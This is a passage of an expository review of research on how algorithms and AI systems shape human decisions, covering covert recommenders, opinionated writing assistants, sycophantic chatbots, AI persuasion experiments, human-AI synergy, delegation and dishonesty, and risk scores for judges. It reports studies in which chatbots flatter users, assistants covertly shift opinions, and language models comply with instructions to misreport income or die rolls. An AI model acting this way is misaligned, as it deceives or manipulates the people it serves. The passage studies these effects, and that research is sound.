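Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, tested whether an algorithm could make people prefer a politician or a dating partner by singling out certain faces. The 1,339 participants in the four experiments first took a sham personality test. They all received the same vague report, which most thought fairly accurate. They then saw photographs of eight invented politicians or dating candidates and rated, from 1 to 9, how willing they were to vote for or message each one. In the open version, four of the eight carried a badge that read "+90% compatibility". In the covert version, four of the faces had instead appeared four or five times in an earlier series of photographs, a method that relies on people's tendency to like what they have seen before.

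The table gives the effect on the ratings of the favoured faces as *d*. An asterisk marks the statistically significant effects.

| Decision | How the algorithm favoured a face | First test | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Badge | 0.56* | 0.49* |
| Voting | Repetition | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Dating | Badge | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Dating | Repetition | 0.24* | 0.41* |

Agudo and Matute conclude that open recommendations work better in politics and covert ones in dating. The badge affected votes about twice as much as dates, but the claim about dating is weaker. In the first test, the badge and the repetition had the same effect, and only one of the two effects was statistically significant. The final experiment supports the claim better, because the difference between the two contexts was significant.

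Participants knew nothing about the politicians except their faces. The researchers left out party membership because it is probably the strongest influence on a vote, and they don't claim that a badge would change a committed opponent's mind. They collected the ratings in the same session, so nobody knows how long the preferences lasted. They also didn't try to hide the repeated photographs, but the ratings can't show whether participants connected the repetition with their liking.

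### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

A writing assistant can favour one side of an issue without explicitly recommending it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made it argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

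In a survey afterwards, 35% of those who had written alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured it (*d* = 0.22). The hostile assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). Laziness doesn't explain much of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant, and about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions.

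Only 10% of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it shared their opinion, and 30% noticed when it contradicted them. The researchers also asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task. The assistant had affected these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, and misremembering an old opinion would make it hard to report that it had changed.

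Demand effects are an unlikely explanation, because only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. But Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions only once, minutes after the writing, on a topic chosen because few people hold entrenched views on it. They also deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant. Their figures therefore show what an assistant could do, but provide little evidence about the products people use at work.

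Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues applied the method to more divisive topics in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The study had over 2,500 participants, and biased suggestions changed opinions more than prepared arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Most participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to The Transmitter.

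It is less clear why suggestions work better than arguments. According to Digital Watch, the researchers' explanation is that users effectively write the biased views themselves, and people tend to adopt opinions they have expressed. But PsyPost reports that opinions also shifted among participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the suggestions and deciding, sentence after sentence, whether to use them may be enough to shift opinions.

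### First answers that drift

The researchers who ran the experiment on invented patients, described in the first section, suspected that a biased system was changing people's first answers as well as their final ones. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tests this idea in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants.

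They began by showing 50 people arrays of twelve faces for half a second and asking whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. Because people's answers were inconsistent, the network could predict them best by exaggerating their slight bias towards "more sad".

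Fifty new participants then judged 300 arrays. For each array, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change their own. People gave their first answers before seeing the network's answer for that array, yet the share of "more sad" among these first answers rose from 49.9% before the network's answers were introduced to 61.4% in the last block of trials. The share hardly changed among people who saw other people's answers instead.

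The network's answers were more biased than human ones, but people's belief that the answers came from a network also mattered. The share in the last block was only 55.3% when the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, and 54.6% when they presented human answers as a network's.

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points, and participants who worked with it raised their own estimates by about two points. An accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, so people can learn both good and bad judgement from a system. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by the researchers' measures the two had equal influence.

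Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, which drew white men in 85% of its pictures of a "financial manager". Participants chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, looked briefly at the generated pictures, and chose again. The share who picked a white man rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, it went from 28% to 27%.

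A system's bias can also counteract a common prejudice. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose personality traits for male and female characters, and a simulated AI recommender made their choices more or less stereotyped depending on the direction of its bias. But participants could see the recommendations as they chose, so some may have followed them without changing their minds.

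None of Glickman and Sharot's experiments tested whether the bias lasted beyond the session, and their tasks were deliberately ambiguous. They point out that someone who is unsure of an answer and thinks a system is better at the task has good reason to learn from it. But a judge who has learned to see cases as her tool does will agree with it before she sees its output, so counting how often she changes her decision after seeing the output won't reveal this influence.

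### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot can influence people just by agreeing with them. Computer scientists use the term sycophancy for a system's tendency to flatter users or endorse what they say. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss their interpersonal conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or one less inclined to agree. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on chatbots and mental health, reports that they were also less ready to take responsibility.

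An exploratory analysis suggests that this happens because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. A user who complains about his sister, for example, might get sympathy but no reminder that she may see the quarrel differently.

Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to use it again. If they noticed the flattery, they didn't rate the chatbot lower for it. This is worse than a mistaken risk score, because the users' ratings give a company a reason to keep the fault. However, the study measured intentions, and people may make up after a quarrel even if they said they wouldn't. Saying they would use the chatbot again is also weaker evidence of dependence than a record of how often they do.

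### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

The largest of these studies, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. In it, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. In the opinion experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

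| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 12.9 |

The human experts had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

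The AI systems' advantage came from how much they could write. They sent an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters needed 95 seconds for 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers randomised the limit on length and speed but did not separately randomise the number of claims, so slower replies may also have contributed to the loss of the advantage.

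Participants were poor at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. But they had to type their appeals without pasting in prepared text, which may have slowed them down.

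In September 2026 the researchers contacted everybody again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the questions about policy, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on what they gave.

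Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as attempts to please the researchers, which is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points may have been real changes of mind that faded, or partly answers that participants gave because a persuader had just spent a quarter of an hour trying to convince them. The follow-up can't distinguish the two.

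### Telling people

Warning people about an influence they don't notice may not protect them from it. In the 2026 study of writing assistants, warnings did not prevent the change of opinion, whether they came before or after the writing. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise cite research that found messages no less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments in a medical setting that tested whether warnings could stop people from following an AI system's mistakes and picking up its bias. Participants in the first experiment learned what percentage of the system's recommendations were wrong. Stating this as a risk of error reduced both problems more than stating it as a level of accuracy, although the two figures contain the same information.

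The tasks may explain the difference. Somebody who classifies medical images can take a warning as a reason to look again, and the image may show that the system is wrong. Somebody who writes an essay on the death penalty has nothing comparable to check, and if they find the suggestions balanced, they will probably think that the warning doesn't apply to them. If so, warnings should work better for risk scores than for chatbots that discuss politics. Researchers could test this by giving the same participants the same warning in both kinds of task.

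Knowing about an issue beforehand offers some protection. AI systems outdid human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about it and by 7.0 points among those who knew little.

### Elections and years of use

These experiments do not establish that chatbots could decide an election. The participants were paid and read what their persuader wrote, whereas most voters ignore most political messages. The shift of 12.9 points was also in agreement with a policy, which can change without changing a vote. Even if one voter in twenty held such a conversation, average agreement across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points on the same day and about 0.1 points several months later. Opposing campaigns could also hold conversations. Still, small effects can matter in a close race, and a campaign might hold its conversations in the last week, before the effect fades.

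Agudo and Matute recount an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the American congressional elections of 2010. A message with pictures of friends who had already voted directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, roughly one in a thousand of those in the experiment, and indirectly led another 280,000 to do so. These figures measure turnout, not whom people voted for.

The effects of daily use over years are even harder to predict. The bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiment grew over 300 trials, while the persuasion in Hackenburg's faded after the conversations stopped. None of the experiments described here lasted long enough to show whether someone who talks to the same chatbot every day would drift further and further, settle at a modest shift, or learn to discount what it writes.

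*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues on real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers found conversations in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. These people were using the chatbot for their own purposes, so the problem is not confined to paid participants. Their favourable ratings also fit what Cheng and colleagues found in experiments, and suggest that a company can't detect the problem by asking users whether they are satisfied.

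Such records have no control group. A user's beliefs may drift during months of talking to a chatbot, but they might have drifted anyway, and people with unusual beliefs may be more likely to seek out a chatbot that agrees with them. Outside researchers also have trouble getting the records. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, because transcripts often contain personal data and because developers could train more persuasive systems on transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect. A chatbot company could create a control group by giving a random group of consenting users a less agreeable version for several months. It would have to describe the experiment to them without revealing so much that they watch for the difference.

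## Experiments on whether people and algorithms decide better together

An accurate system and an attentive user may still do worse together than one of them would alone. Researchers therefore test for augmentation, which means that a person does better with the system than without it, and for synergy, which is harder to achieve because the two together must do better than either would alone. A court that must have a human judge will mostly care about augmentation, since it can't leave the decision to the tool. An office that could automate its decisions also needs to know about synergy, because without it the better of the two could do the job at least as well alone.

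### When a pair beats both of its members

Suppose a judge and a tool answer the same yes/no questions, and the judge keeps her answer whenever the tool agrees with it. Her score can then change only on questions where they disagree. Let n1 be the number of cases that only the tool gets right, and n2 the number that only the judge gets right. She switches to the tool's answer in a share p of the n1 cases and keeps her own in a share q of the n2 cases.

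Compared with working alone, she gains p × n1 right answers by switching and loses (1 − q) × n2. The pair therefore beats the judge when

p × n1 > (1 − q) × n2.

Compared with the tool alone, the pair gains the q × n2 cases in which she rightly holds firm and loses the (1 − p) × n1 cases in which she rejects good advice. It beats the tool when

q × n2 > (1 − p) × n1.

In the 100 invented cases from the first section, n1 was 22, n2 was 12, and p and q were both 0.5. The pair does better than the judge because 11 is more than 6. But it does worse than the tool alone, with 75 right answers to the tool's 80, because 6 is less than 11.

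If p stays at 0.5, q has to exceed 11/12, so she must hold firm in all twelve cases. If p rises to 0.8, she rejects good advice in 4.4 cases on average, and q has to exceed 4.4 ÷ 12, or about 0.37. That is lower than the 0.5 she started with, but harder to reach than it looks, because people who accept more good advice tend to accept more bad advice too. A judge who switched in 80% of all disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong, would have a q of only 0.2.

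The second condition holds only if q ÷ (1 − p) exceeds n1 ÷ n2, so she must reject wrong advice more than about 1.8 times as often as right advice. A judge who can't tell right advice from wrong rejects both equally often. She beats the tool only if she was already better than it, and then taking its advice makes her worse on average. Synergy therefore always requires some ability to recognise bad advice.

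*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this condition and applies it to seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's advice and decided again. The researchers simulated the advice in five studies and used a real system in the other two, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions. The values of p and q below follow from their counts.

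| Study | n1 | n2 | p | q | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 284 | 223 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 173 | 83 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 1,025 | 485 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 534 | 397 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 519 | 635 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
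| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 1,078 | 1,494 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 47 | 50 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 79% | 78% | 88% |

Only the last three studies show synergy, and in all three the clinicians were at least slightly better than the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest a different explanation, that clinicians rejected too much good advice. In the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in 85% to 91% of the cases where only they were right, so they did correct the AI. But they also rejected its advice in 59% to 84% of the cases where only the AI was right.

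Sticking to one's own answer in this way works better for the stronger partner. With the tool's help, someone with a p of 0.35 and a q of 0.85 beats the tool as long as n1 is less than 1.3 times n2, and improves on her own score as long as n2 is less than 2.3 times n1. She can therefore be much better than the tool and still benefit from using it, but if the tool is much better than she is, the two together score lower than the tool alone.

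The X-ray study also violates the assumption that people keep their answer when the tool agrees with it. The orthopaedists changed their minds in 10 of the 14 cases where they and the AI had both been wrong, and in 16 of the 177 where both had been right. The result was a net loss of six right answers, far fewer than they gained in the cases where they and the AI had disagreed. The nine-point gain is the least certain in the table because it is based on only 288 decisions.

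### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples. On average, pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

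On average, when people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). For example, in one set of experiments, the AI identified 73% of birds correctly, people 81%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored only 55%, and the two together 69%.

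Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Judging by the clinical data, people's stubbornness may also contribute, since a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. The experimenters did not isolate either explanation, because they did not randomly assign people to be better or worse than the AI.

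The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone in decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and seemed to do better when they created something such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain could be chance, as it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two task types is statistically significant. Writing a text involves routine parts that a person can leave to the machine, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI both did the entire task and one answer had to be chosen. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, too few to establish whether that works better.

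The −0.23 is not a reliable forecast for courts, because results varied widely between experiments and most measured average accuracy, which counts all errors equally. A judge who does not improve a tool's average accuracy may still be worth having if she catches its rare, disastrous errors. The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few involved chatbots.

### Practice and feedback

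The participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 average in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, first posted in December 2025, and recorded what participants could have learned from. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

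When participants received feedback, pairs did slightly better on average than the better partner alone (*g* = 0.12), and when they did not, pairs did worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was greater when the AI also explained its advice. Pairs then did clearly worse than the better partner without feedback (*g* = −0.31) and possibly better with it (*g* = 0.30). People who learn each time whether the advice was right can work out which explanations to believe, instead of judging them only by how convincing they sound.

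That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The figure for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although Berger and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for the characteristics recorded in the original analysis. In three studies with data on each case, they also found that people learned to side with a better AI when they had useful information to go on. This improves the pair's score but could only bring it closer to the AI's.

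Many institutions can't provide good feedback on decisions. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within weeks, but a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have come to court.

### Experiments with generative AI

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers. Their run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to −0.20.

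Most of this research can't test synergy, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. This supports the explanation for creative tasks in the earlier analysis, but the researchers call the finding exploratory. The automated method is also new. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system that repeated the reviewing stage agreed with 83% of the original decisions.

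Two trials with doctors show how much the result can depend on the task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with conventional resources 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models*, a review of surgical care, reports that in a trial with 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

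Models newer than GPT-4 make synergy harder to reach. Suppose the tool in the invented example improves to 95 right answers while the judge stays at 70, with n1 at 28 and n2 at 3. Even if she caught all three of the mistakes she could correct, she would have to accept nearly 90% of the tool's good advice for the two together to beat the tool.

People can still contribute a good deal to tasks that have no single answer. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that mixed people with AI agents scored 87.8 on a creative search task, while agent-only groups scored between 64 and 73. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1. Agent-only groups that combined the two models scored only 72.8, so variety among the models does not fully explain the advantage of including people.

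### Why pairs fall short

The condition for synergy fails most obviously when people do not recognise bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. Experience reduced this drop but did not prevent it. The clinicians in the seven studies above resisted wrong advice much more often, perhaps because they had already recorded their own diagnosis.

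A better tool may make its users less watchful (see the section on deference). In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, cited in the same paper, recruiters with a high-quality AI system evaluated CVs less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In terms of the condition, improving the tool lowered q.

Even a careful person can add little if she and the tool make the same mistakes. A pair that chooses between two answers can at most get right every case that either partner gets right, which is 92 cases in the invented example. If all of the judge's 70 right answers were among the tool's 80, n2 would be zero and the ceiling would be 80, the tool's own score.

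Overlap can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a judge knows two things about a defendant. His missed appointments triple the odds that he will miss the hearing, and his steady job cuts them to a fifth. If the odds were otherwise even, they are now 3 to 5, and she expects him to attend. A tool that uses only the appointments puts the odds at 3 to 1 and predicts that he will not. If she treats this as fresh evidence and triples her odds again, she gets 9 to 5 and changes her mind. But the prediction is based only on appointments she had already counted, so she should have kept her first answer.

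*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. The model depends mainly on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has and how much weight she gives to the AI. If she trusts the AI fully and already has more than half of its evidence, making the AI more accurate can make her decisions worse, because she counts more evidence twice. Trusting the AI somewhat less can then protect her. A developer could also improve the pair's decisions without making the AI more accurate, by training it on what the person lacks.

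They tested the model on existing data from 643 people who had answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that the model recommends. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people working with it. The researchers estimate that the right level of trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The evidence that people and the AI had in common was too limited to measure how well people allow for overlap, so the experiment supports the model's account of trust better than its account of double counting.

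As the section on deference described, explanations often make both good and bad advice more persuasive, which raises p and lowers q. If the tool scores higher than the person, the pair's score rises, but only towards the tool's own score, which it reaches when the person accepts everything. This could be why explanations were associated with better results in *AutoAnalysis* when pairs were compared with people alone. Campagner and colleagues recommend telling people how reliable a particular output is, or showing them alternative diagnoses, so that they have a reason to accept some advice and reject the rest.

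### Handing over the act

All of these experiments measure how many answers the pair gets right. When people instruct a machine to act for them, the instructions matter too, because people may request something they would not do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports 13 experiments on this. Participants watched die rolls that nobody else could see and earned more for reporting higher numbers.

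The first study had 597 participants. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. The rest had to instruct a machine to report for them, and their honesty depended on how they did so:

- About 75% were honest if they had to write down which number it should report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest if they chose example data to train it on.
- About 15% were honest if they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

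The researchers assigned these methods at random, so the method caused the difference. A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to do so. The dial offered more ways to be slightly dishonest than honest, but the pattern held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people. The sums were only a few cents per roll, and most people may need a better excuse to cheat when the stakes are higher.

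In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. They did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to in the die-roll task, and did so only slightly more in a task about declaring income for tax. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, although refusing cost them money. Language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Adding a message to the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting reduced the models' cheating most, but some usually remained. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

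A benefits office could run into the same problem without anyone intending it. A manager who had to write the rule "refuse eligible applicants with incomplete forms" would see what she was asking for. If she set a spending target instead, the software might find that rule for her, and each caseworker who approved its recommendations could be perfectly accurate by her standard.

### Agents that leave people less to decide

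AI agents take delegation further because they choose many of the intermediate steps themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that this weakens people's ability to supervise them. Users have to follow an agent's plans, tool choices and messages to other software, which often appear faster than anyone can read them. Agents interrupt to ask for permission, and after enough requests people stop paying close attention, which the industry calls approval fatigue. As with other systems in daily use, users also risk losing the skills they need to spot mistakes, which Lisanne Bainbridge described as an irony of automation in 1983.

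The condition for synergy shows why having fewer decisions to make can matter even for an alert supervisor. Suppose an agent prepares a benefits decision in 40 steps and asks the caseworker to approve three. If only a third of its mistakes are visible at those points, her q can't exceed one third. If she accepts 90% of the agent's good work, she can still improve on it when n1 is 22 and n2 is 12, because she needs a q of only 0.18. When n1 is 28 and n2 is 3, she needs a q of 0.93, which she can't reach however carefully she concentrates.

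Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the systems. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans that are hard to check. They describe this as a potential loop and don't show that it has happened.

This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence is close to the subject, such as research on experienced developers who assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed the tests. Other evidence is more distant, such as recordings of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Several accounts of bored and distracted supervisors are self-reports. Taken together, the evidence makes the argument credible for people who approve agents' work all day, but it does not show how quickly supervision deteriorates or whether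 it recovers after a break.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge the results of search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, as others expect, because reading them takes the same attention that the work wears out.

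They recommend that people record their own view before seeing the agent's, regularly do the task without AI, and review related actions together instead of one at a time. Employers could also plant mistakes, as in the hypothetical offices described earlier, and track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are also workplace surveillance. If managers used them to assess staff, a caseworker could protect herself by leaving each file open for a few extra minutes without reading it.

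## Field studies of judges who receive risk scores

Judges differ from most participants in the experiments described so far. They know things about a defendant that are not on any form, they may have aims other than predicting correctly, and their decisions can put people in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk assessment instruments in criminal courts and use a simple notation to separate these differences.

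Y is the event that the tool and the judge try to predict, such as a missed court date. The tool predicts Y from X, the recorded facts, which include age, charges and earlier convictions. The judge has X and also U, relevant facts that nobody has entered in the database, such as a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo. Noise, written ε, also affects her prediction. It is anything that influences her but carries little information about Y, such as her own tiredness. The tool's prediction is f(X) and the judge's is g(X, U, ε), where f and g are the ways they turn information into a prediction. Her decision, D, may also reflect aims such as deterring others or punishing the offender as he deserves.

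Judges' decisions can vary considerably for reasons unrelated to the case. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) cites research showing that judges in Louisiana give sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly loses, and that the effect is larger for judges who studied there. Judges may also use the information about a case crudely. In an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of three quarters of the participants, and Dhami later found the same pattern in the records of two British courts.

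The notation separates three questions that people often confuse: whether the tool predicts Y well, whether it predicts Y better than judges do, and whether judges decide differently when they have it. A tool can predict fairly well but no better than judges. It can also predict better than judges without changing their decisions, because they ignore it.

### How well the tools predict

Researchers usually measure how well a tool predicts by the area under the curve (AUC). For a tool that predicts missed court dates, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who missed a date had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who attended. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect predictions would give 1. The percentage of correct predictions can mislead, because if only 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that rates everybody as safe is right 95% of the time.

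Earlier reviews cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools used before trial, and between 0.57 and 0.75 in the larger studies of tools used at sentencing. So the tools predict better than chance, but even one with an AUC of 0.7 gives the wrong person the higher risk score in three of every ten pairs where one person has the predicted outcome and the other does not. Most of the tools add up points for a few facts, using statistical methods older than machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning tool in use, by Pennsylvania's parole board.

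Most studies measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend on how many police officers work in an area. Data on missed court dates are more reliable because the court records them itself. Few studies check whether a tool is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the people it rates at a 10% risk reoffend.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

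Comparing a tool with judges is harder because researchers see only what follows from the decision the judge made. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a tool rates 100 defendants "high" and recommends jailing them all. The judge jails 40 and releases 60, of whom 18 (30%) miss their hearings. To find out whether she jailed the right people, a researcher would have to know how many of the 40 would have missed their hearings if released, which nobody can observe because they were in jail.

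A researcher might assume that the jailed defendants were like the released ones, because the tool gave them the same rating. That assumption ignores U and ε, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| How the judge picked the 40 | Would have missed the hearing | Jailed unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| On nothing that bears on the risk | 12 | 28 |
| On useful unrecorded facts, such as plans to leave the state | 24 | 16 |
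| On misleading impressions, such as a rude manner | 8 | 32 |

The court's records would be identical in all three rows. A researcher who assumes the first row is correct will conclude that the judge added nothing, even if she identified most of the people who were about to leave.

The judge's other aims cause a separate problem. Ten of the 60 people she released were each the only carer of a small child. She expected five of them to miss their hearings, and five did, but she released all ten because she thought it worse for their children to go into care. A researcher who treats every release as a prediction that the defendant will attend counts five mistakes, although her prediction was right. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. It is worst in sentencing, where punishment and deterrence are legitimate aims, and milder in bail hearings, where the law often specifies which risks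 judges should consider.

### Lenient and strict judges

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. They chose bail because the law limits judges in these decisions to predicting how a defendant will behave if released, which leaves less room for other aims. Courts also assign the cases to judges at random. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, two of Kleinberg's co-authors, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

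Random assignment of defendants to judges lets researchers compare an algorithm's choices with a judge's. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 randomly assigned defendants, so the two groups should be much alike. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their hearings. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss theirs. Suppose the 20 of the lenient judge's 90 with the highest algorithmic risk scores had been jailed instead. If 10 of those 20 were among the people who missed their hearings, 70 people would have been released, as under the strict judge, with 8 missed hearings instead of 12.

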